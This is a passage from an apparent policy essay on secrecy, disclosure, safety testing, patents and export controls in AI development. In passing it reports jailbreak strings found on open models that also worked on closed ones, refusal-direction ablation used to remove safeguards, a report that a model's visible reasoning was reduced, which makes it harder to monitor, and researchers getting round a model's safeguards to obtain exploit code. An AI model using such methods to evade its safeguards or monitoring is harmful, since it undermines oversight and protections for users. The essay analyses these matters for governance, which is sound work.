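An advanced laboratory now expects to lose 1.5, so it warns only if preparing the warning costs less than 1.8, which happens 15% of the time. Any other laboratory expects to lose 0.5 and warns 23% of the time. Advanced laboratories then send exactly 60% of the warnings, so the rival expects to do equally well by speeding up or keeping to its plans.

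In the same example, the precautions that follow a warning lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. The rival speeds up half the time, so each warning lowers the risk by 1 point on average. If a subsidy doubles the value of a warning to 6.6, laboratories send twice as many, but the rival then always speeds up, so each warning raises the risk by 1 point.

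Ding also considers a confidential channel for warning defenders without informing the rival. It reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3. The table shows the results of Ding's formulas for both values of a warning, with and without this channel. The last column gives the average over all projects, including the 80% that find no danger.

| Value of a public warning | Confidential channel | Advanced laboratories that report | Others that report | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk |
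|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | No | 15% | 23% | 50% | −0.035 points |
| 6.6 | No | 30% | 47% | 100% | +0.070 points |
| 3.3 | Yes | 25% | 27% | 8% | −0.130 points |
| 6.6 | Yes | 53% | 54% | 8% | −0.268 points |

The confidential channel makes the larger subsidy safe because an advanced laboratory loses only 0.25 in value by using it. If the rival sped up after more than 8% of public warnings, all advanced laboratories would report confidentially, and the rival would then have no reason to speed up after a public warning.

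Advanced laboratories send 60% of the public warnings in every row, so a regulator that only counted warnings and checked their quality would miss the change in the rival's behaviour.

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always lower the risk when they are not subsidized. The laboratory has to pay for its own warning, so it sends one only if the precautions are worth more to it than the harm from a faster rival. Warnings might not lower the risk if they protected the laboratory's own customers while the faster race endangered everyone else.

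The model's numbers are illustrative, and there is little evidence on how rivals respond to real warnings. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This suggests that laboratories react to news of a rival's progress, but the rumours weren't a safety warning. Warnings in the model also contain no direct information about performance, whereas Anthropic published test scores with its announcement. A laboratory could reduce the problem by leaving such scores out.

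### Testing a model without permission

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, reverse engineer a model or extract data in bulk. A safety researcher may need to do all of these. Around the end of 2023, Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from films.

Hacking law is probably a smaller obstacle for researchers than losing an account, though they often worry about it. As with distillation, *Van Buren* generally protects researchers who use an ordinary account, but those who return under a false name after a ban are at greater risk. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover testing for bias or dangerous advice.

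Another US law forbids breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI's trustworthiness. It concluded that researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in 2024 to address this control. Developers would promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for safety research done in good faith and reported responsibly. An independent body such as a university could help decide who qualifies. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues also proposed standard reports and a central office that would tell every affected developer about each flaw. This would be useful because an attack on one model often works on others.

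A distiller could pretend to be a researcher, since both may send thousands of similar questions. Vetting people in advance reduces this risk, but it favours established institutions over people like Southen. A reasonable compromise would be to let anyone report a flaw without fear of a lawsuit, but require proof of identity for tests that need unusually heavy use.

### What evaluators agree to keep secret

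Outsiders who test a model before its release usually work under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts. Evaluators may use their findings in non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Under the contracts, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything an evaluator discovers by using them. In one extract, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which evaluators must keep confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets.

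These terms matter most when a developer never releases a model. The terms in one extract let researchers publish results from the version OpenAI has released publicly. But if OpenAI used a model only internally, perhaps because it was too dangerous to sell, an evaluator would need permission to publish the reason. OpenAI has since publicly backed more freedom for evaluators, though it reportedly objected in private.

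In return, evaluators get access that customers don't. OpenAI has given some of them early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and direct views of a model's reasoning. It offers to pay all of them regardless of the result. These agreements don't prevent publication altogether. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports that OpenAI reviewed first, though readers can't tell what the review removed.

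Evaluators have little power to demand better terms because the tests are voluntary. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can refuse to be tested.

### Secret models and secret test questions

Evaluators also keep test questions secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train the model to answer them without making it safer in general. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI developer wouldn't need software to recognise a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and runs the model itself.

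Outside testing can create a mutual privacy problem, in which the evaluator and the developer each need something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the weights to study a model's internal workings, or the training data to interpret its answers. The developer may want to watch the evaluator to make sure it stays within the agreed limits, which could reveal the test questions. Most outside tests run on the developer's own servers, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to record the questions.

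A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and report only the result. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer's hardware, requires less trust in any one person. It encrypts data even while a program is using it, so the machine's operator can't read it. Both sides agree on the testing program. The developer then loads its encrypted weights, the evaluator loads its encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the results they agreed to share.

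*Double Blind Evals* (November 2026) reported a test in which Google's model weights and the evaluators' questions both stayed secret. Its authors believe this was the first such test of a frontier-class proprietary model with a private set of questions. Researchers from Google, Singapore's AI safety institute and three other organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on part of a safety benchmark called AILuminate, using one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. In an earlier demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe, the evaluators could see the model's design.

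This is promising, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model, and the largest ones run on many chips at once. *AI Security Priorities* explains that protecting such a system also means securing the connections between machines and the delivery of outputs. Researchers also learn less from asking a model questions than from studying its internal workings. An enclave could in principle run programs that study those workings, but the developer would have to check that the results didn't give away the weights.

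Some improvements don't need new hardware. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary code, so that evaluators can identify the version they tested and compare it with the one customers get. Such a code needn't reveal anything about how the model works. Developers could also show evaluators the probabilities a model assigns to each word, so that they would have to repeat a test fewer times. These probabilities can reveal part of the model's design, but a contract could forbid evaluators to use them to work that out.

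### What researchers learn from open weights

Researchers can use open-weight models without an account or an agreement, and can study their internal workings. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of near-nonsense text that made the models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models, including ChatGPT.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether each one refused a request. Removing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The finding helps explain why safety training is so fragile, but it also gave people an easy way to remove safeguards. Tools such as Heretic use a version of this method.

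Open models can't replace access to closed ones, because some dangers may appear first in frontier models that outsiders can't inspect. Developers of open models also rarely publish their training data, which makes it hard to trace where a behaviour came from.

### Redactions under California and EU law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. A developer may redact whatever it needs to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

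The law doesn't require anyone to weigh the public's interest in a fact against the developer's, so a test result could be important to public safety and still qualify for redaction as a trade secret. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days, but California's public records law doesn't apply to those reports.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers tell the public less than they tell the regulator. Those that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market. According to TNW, the report covers the developer's tests and safeguards and includes any reports from outside evaluators. It must also contain five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from every relevant test. The public may get only a summary, from which the developer can remove commercially sensitive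 information.

The European approach is better for most trade secrets, because it lets the regulator see them while keeping them from rivals. Its value depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to read the reports. Regulators also can't learn much about rare failures from five samples of a test with thousands of questions.

American lawmakers could require more disclosure, within constitutional limits. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that pesticide safety data could be a company's property, so the government might owe compensation if it promised secrecy and then published the data. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law allowed publication. In 2002, however, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each tobacco brand. A rule that requires companies to disclose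 trade secrets only to a regulator is therefore legally safer than one that forces publication.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees know more than outside evaluators, so confidentiality rules can limit the spread of safety research even at a company that supports outside testing. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate.

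OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

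The three dispute this in a letter published on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

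They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They fear that the dismissals will discourage colleagues from speaking up and give OpenAI a reason to restrict outside evaluators.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, including secrets that protect the public. But employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid contacts that the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this effect without publishing the evidence by stating clearly what staff may tell an evaluator and who can approve sharing anything else.

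Legal protections for employees cover only some disclosures. The federal trade secrets act protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Neither law clearly protects someone who tells an outside evaluator such as METR more than the company allowed.

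### Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

A laboratory that wants to share its safety research with rivals must also consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most joint projects by their overall effect on competition. Sharing a way to detect deception in a model, or a list of known attacks, should normally be lawful. The legal risk is much greater if companies exchange release dates and research plans, or agree to hold products back.

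This caution is well founded. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of using an agreement on sharing pollution-control technology to avoid competing to install it. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

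Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, and that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

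Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. They suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily if the technology changes.

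The Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is legally much harder to defend than sharing safety research. For sharing research, guidance should be enough. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement could cover attacks on AI models, test methods and safety incidents, but exclude prices and release plans. Developers could then no longer use antitrust concerns as an excuse to withhold their safety research.

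### Which secrets protect the public

Secrecy protects the public when outsiders could use the information to do harm, but it mostly protects the firm when the main danger is that a rival would sell more.

| Secret | Whom secrecy mainly protects | Who should still have access |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a dangerous model | The public and the firm | Vetted evaluators, under controls |
| Unfixed flaws and working attacks | The public, until someone fixes them | Affected companies and defenders |
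| An evaluator's test questions | The public | Other trusted evaluators |
| Methods that make models more capable | Mostly the firm | A regulator, if the method affects safety |
| Results of danger tests, and serious incidents | Mostly the firm | Everyone, without details that help attackers |
| Safety methods that add little capability | The firm | Everyone |

Ding's model suggests that a company should tell defenders about a dangerous capability before it tells the public. The delay gives defenders time to act, and leaving out performance scores gives rivals less reason to hurry. But the delay should have a limit, since a company could otherwise call any embarrassing result dangerous and never publish it.

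Methods that raise capability are the hardest to classify, because a secret that protects a firm's lead may also give it time for safety work. In September 2026, reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately made less of Astra's reasoning visible to improve the model's performance. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the reports when TNW covered them. If they are right, publishing the method could encourage other developers to make their models harder to monitor, but keeping it secret from everyone would leave regulators unable to judge how much oversight OpenAI had given up. A confidential report to a regulator and a public statement of how well OpenAI can still monitor the model would avoid both problems.

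## Patent pools, compulsory licences and rights with safety conditions

A company that profits from keeping a safety method secret may still share it if it gets something in return or if the law requires it to. Other industries have tried both approaches, mostly with patents. AI developers keep most of their valuable knowledge secret instead of patenting it, so these approaches may achieve less in AI.

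### Patent pools and pledges

In a patent pool, companies license their patents to each other and often to outsiders on standard terms. A maker of DVD players, for example, could get licences from eight large patent owners through one group. Calvin and Leung suggested that AI developers could form a pool whose members share their patents and agree on ethical standards for using them. The pool could admit only companies that met the standards, and could refuse to license a maker of autonomous weapons. A company that used the patents without a licence would risk a lawsuit.

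That threat works only if the patents are hard to avoid. Suppose a start-up outside the pool expects patent disputes to cost it $2 million a year, while the pool's safety tests would cost it $10 million. It would save money by staying out. OpenAI and Anthropic would add little to a pool because they apply for so few patents. Google, Microsoft and Samsung could form a stronger one, but they would have to threaten other companies with patents they have mostly held for defence.

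Calvin and Leung left trade secrets out of their analysis because information about them is hard to get, but they mentioned that members of a pool could share secrets as well as patents. Sharing secrets would spread safety knowledge further, but it is harder to undo than licensing patents, because a patent owner can end a licence and sue, whereas a company that leaves the pool still knows what it has learned. Calvin and Leung also warned that close coordination, or a joint refusal to license, could break antitrust law.

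Users may also reject the conditions. Facebook once tried to add a term to the licence for its free programming software, React, that would end the right to use React for anyone who sued Facebook over patents. It dropped the plan after programmers objected. A pool's ban on military use would also have a large gap, because the US government can use patented inventions and copyrighted works without the owner's permission.

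Pools may also slow innovation. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser (2016) studied 20 American industries in the 1930s, when the government tolerated pools that antitrust law would normally have stopped. Patenting fell by about 14% after companies formed a pool, mainly where the pool combined competing technologies. In AI, a slower pace might give safety research time to catch up, but a pool of safety patents could also weaken the incentive to improve on the patented techniques.

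A pledge is simpler, because the owner promises to let people use a patent. From 2008, IBM, Sony and other companies pledged patents on environmental technology. Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers (2013) found no sign that the pledged inventions spread faster than similar ones. One likely reason is that the companies gave permission but no help in using the inventions.

### German patents and Bell Laboratories

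A compulsory licence lets others use a patent without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. The United States tried this on a large scale with German patents during and after the First World War. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, the government confiscated 4,706 German-owned patents and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Several firms could license the same patent, and each paid a royalty.

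Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare the change in American patenting in narrow fields of chemistry that received compulsory licences with the change in fields that didn't. Licensing increased invention by Americans by 20%.

The increase took several years to appear, probably because the patents didn't explain everything a manufacturer needed to know. DuPont had access to German dye patents but struggled to make the dyes, and around 1920 it hired chemists away from German companies.

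Compulsory licensing doesn't seem to have discouraged German inventors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that it was associated with 28% more invention in Germany. They think the true effect may be larger, because the fields with licences were already doing worse. But German companies could treat the seizure of their patents as a result of the war. Companies that expected a government to license their inventions routinely might invest less.

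The second large test came in 1956, when the telephone company Bell settled an antitrust case. It had to license all of its about 7,800 existing patents without charging royalties and supply technical information for a reasonable fee. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) compared later citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents from the same years. Citations by other companies rose by roughly 17% in the first five years, and young, small companies accounted for most of the increase.

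The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications, the industry that the antitrust case was about. Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own manufacturing company, so a rival that could now copy a Bell switch under a free licence had almost nobody to sell it to.

### A licence without know-how or chips

A compulsory licence for AI patents would probably do much less than the licensing of the German or Bell patents did. Those patents described much of what their owners knew, whereas several frontier developers have hardly any patents to license. A government would have to force them to share weights or know-how instead.

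Access to weights might not create new competitors either. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that opening weights achieves little if a few firms still control the computing power. A university could study a leading model's weights on rented chips, but it couldn't afford to serve millions of customers or train the next model. The leading developers would keep their market, as Bell did in telecommunications. Compulsory access could be more useful in fields that large AI developers don't dominate, such as specialised medical software.

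Bell had shown earlier how to transfer know-how. In 1952 it charged companies $25,000 each for a transistor licence and then taught their engineers for nine days, including a factory visit. An AI laboratory could similarly teach rivals to run a safety test, but if it had to teach them its training methods, it would also speed up their AI development.

Suppose compulsory teaching doubled the leakage rate from 5% of the gap each month to 10%. Under the earlier formula for a leader and a follower, a six-month lead would shrink to about four months within a year and to three in the long run. In the race model, the winner's safety would eventually fall from 0.4 to 0.2, unless sharing also halved enmity by making second place more valuable. A compulsory licence is therefore safer if it covers only methods that add little capability.

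### Opening some parts of a model

Choosing what to share is easier if the law treats the parts of an AI system separately. Nobel and colleagues divide a system into eight parts: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), operating controls and records, applications, and the people who build it. They argue each part can be more or less open. For example, an auditor might be able to search a dataset without copying it, or the public might see a model's test records but not its weights.

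American liability law currently encourages the wrong choices. A developer that publishes its safety tests and operating logs gives injured people evidence to use in court, while one that publishes powerful model weights "as is" can disclaim responsibility and argue that it no longer controls what happens. Publishing the weights may therefore carry less legal risk than publishing the records, even though it is irreversible.

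Lawmakers could reverse this by protecting developers who disclose test results, while making it harder to escape liability for releasing dangerous weights. The protection should cover the disclosure, not the harm that a disclosed test predicted. Otherwise a developer could publish a warning and then release the model without fear of being sued. Governments could also buy AI only from companies that publish adequate documentation. This requirement would let companies keep their weights secret and would apply only to those that want government contracts.

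The approach has limits because the parts depend on each other. A published system prompt may show users how to get round a safeguard, and a log of failed attacks may help someone design a better attack. Nobel and colleagues also warn that heavy liability could drive out small open projects that can't afford lawsuits. They offer a way to analyse these choices but don't say which combination is best.

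### Protection in return for security and testing

A government could also offer developers a legal right on condition that they take precautions. For example, it could let a developer sue people who knowingly used stolen copies of its model, but only if the developer had kept the weights secure and let an evaluator test the model. The public could also receive a summary of the test results.

Patents already come with a condition, since an inventor has to publish the invention to get a patent. But the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an application secret for national security reasons. Calvin and Leung report that 5,792 applications were under such orders in 2018.

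Drug law offers a closer example. Since 1997, an American drug company that tests a medicine in children at the regulator's request can get six more months without generic competition, whatever the results. The reward bears little relation to the cost of the tests. Jennifer Li and colleagues (2007) estimated that, for nine drugs, the company's net return ranged from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of about $508 million.

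The main difficulty with attaching safety conditions to intellectual property rights in AI is that the rights might be worth too little to developers. Suppose a new right in weights would save a developer $30 million a year in expected losses from theft, but the required security would cost $200 million. A developer that didn't already need that security would forgo the right and rely on ordinary trade secret law. Developers would be more likely to accept the conditions in return for something they want more, such as clear permission to train on published text.

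The law could also require developers to deposit a copy of the weights with a regulator. Inventors who patent a microorganism already deposit a sample with an approved laboratory, because a written description isn't enough to reproduce it. The regulator could then investigate an accident even if the developer had deleted the model or gone out of business.

But a store of leading models would attract thieves. If five developers each faced a 2% chance of theft a year and the regulator's store faced the same chance, each model's risk would almost double, and one break-in could expose all five. It would be safer to deposit only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, and test the model on the developer's own computers. The fingerprint would prove which model the evaluators had tested, but the regulator would still depend on the developer to keep the file.

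### The June 2026 export controls

Export controls can restrict who receives a model even if nobody owns a copyright in its weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to selected organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could access either model.

Four members of Congress (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that they understood the licence requirement to apply worldwide and to cover re-exports and transfers as well as exports. On paper, such a rule can therefore bind a third party who gets the weights from someone else, which a contract usually can't do.

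The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

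The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the members of Congress were also asking whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, in which case the order would do little to keep it from attackers.

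Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments.

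The result was close to a conditional right, with access to foreign customers as the reward. An executive order earlier that month had asked developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Mills (2026) notes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order ruled out compulsory licensing before release. But S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control agency, later told Congress that the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies didn't cooperate.

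A government can act on a danger to the public that the model's owner would ignore, and it can act quickly. The June order took effect within hours, but that speed meant less due process. The department acted through a letter to one company, and Kessler said the letter didn't need the review by other departments that an export licence goes through. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. Such a process would also let other developers know what to avoid.

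The legal basis for restricting access to AI models and the publication of their weights is uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that export law developed around transfers of an identifiable item, but Anthropic's customers send questions to a model that stays on a server. Controls on publishing weights could also conflict with the right to free speech. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway.

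An earlier rule showed how hard it is to control open weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule exempted models with freely available weights. A developer could therefore have escaped the control by making its weights available to everyone. Nobel and colleagues explain that an effective ban on sharing open models with foreigners would also have restricted open development at home. The government announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

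Once a model's weights are public, controls on chips have a better chance of limiting its use. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could stop some companies from running a very large model they had already downloaded, but would do little about a smaller model that runs on ordinary hardware.

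### How the tools could change a race

The table lists the likely effects on a race between developers. These are judgements based on theory and other industries, because nobody has measured the effects for AI.

| Tool | Leader's lead | Prize for winning | Number of rivals | Visibility of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent pool or pledge | Little change | Slightly smaller | Little change | Little change |
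| Compulsory licence for patents | Little change | Slightly smaller | Slightly more | Little change |
| Compulsory sharing of training know-how | Shorter | Smaller | More, if they can get chips | Higher |
| Publishing test results but not weights | Little change | Little change | Little change | Higher |
| Protection for weights in return for security and testing | Longer | Little change | Fewer, if the conditions are expensive | Higher |
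| Export control on closed weights | Longer over foreign rivals | Smaller, if foreign sales stop | Fewer at first, perhaps more later | Higher for the government |

The effects of an export control could change most over time. At first, foreign developers lose access to both the model's answers and its weights, so they can't easily distil it, and the leader's advantage grows even without the sanctions that Congress has considered. Later, foreign customers who have also lost access may pay for alternatives that the US government can't switch off. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch" and said it showed why Europe needed its own AI. If Europe responded by funding new frontier developers, the control would have added competitors to the race, even though it was meant to contain a dangerous capability.
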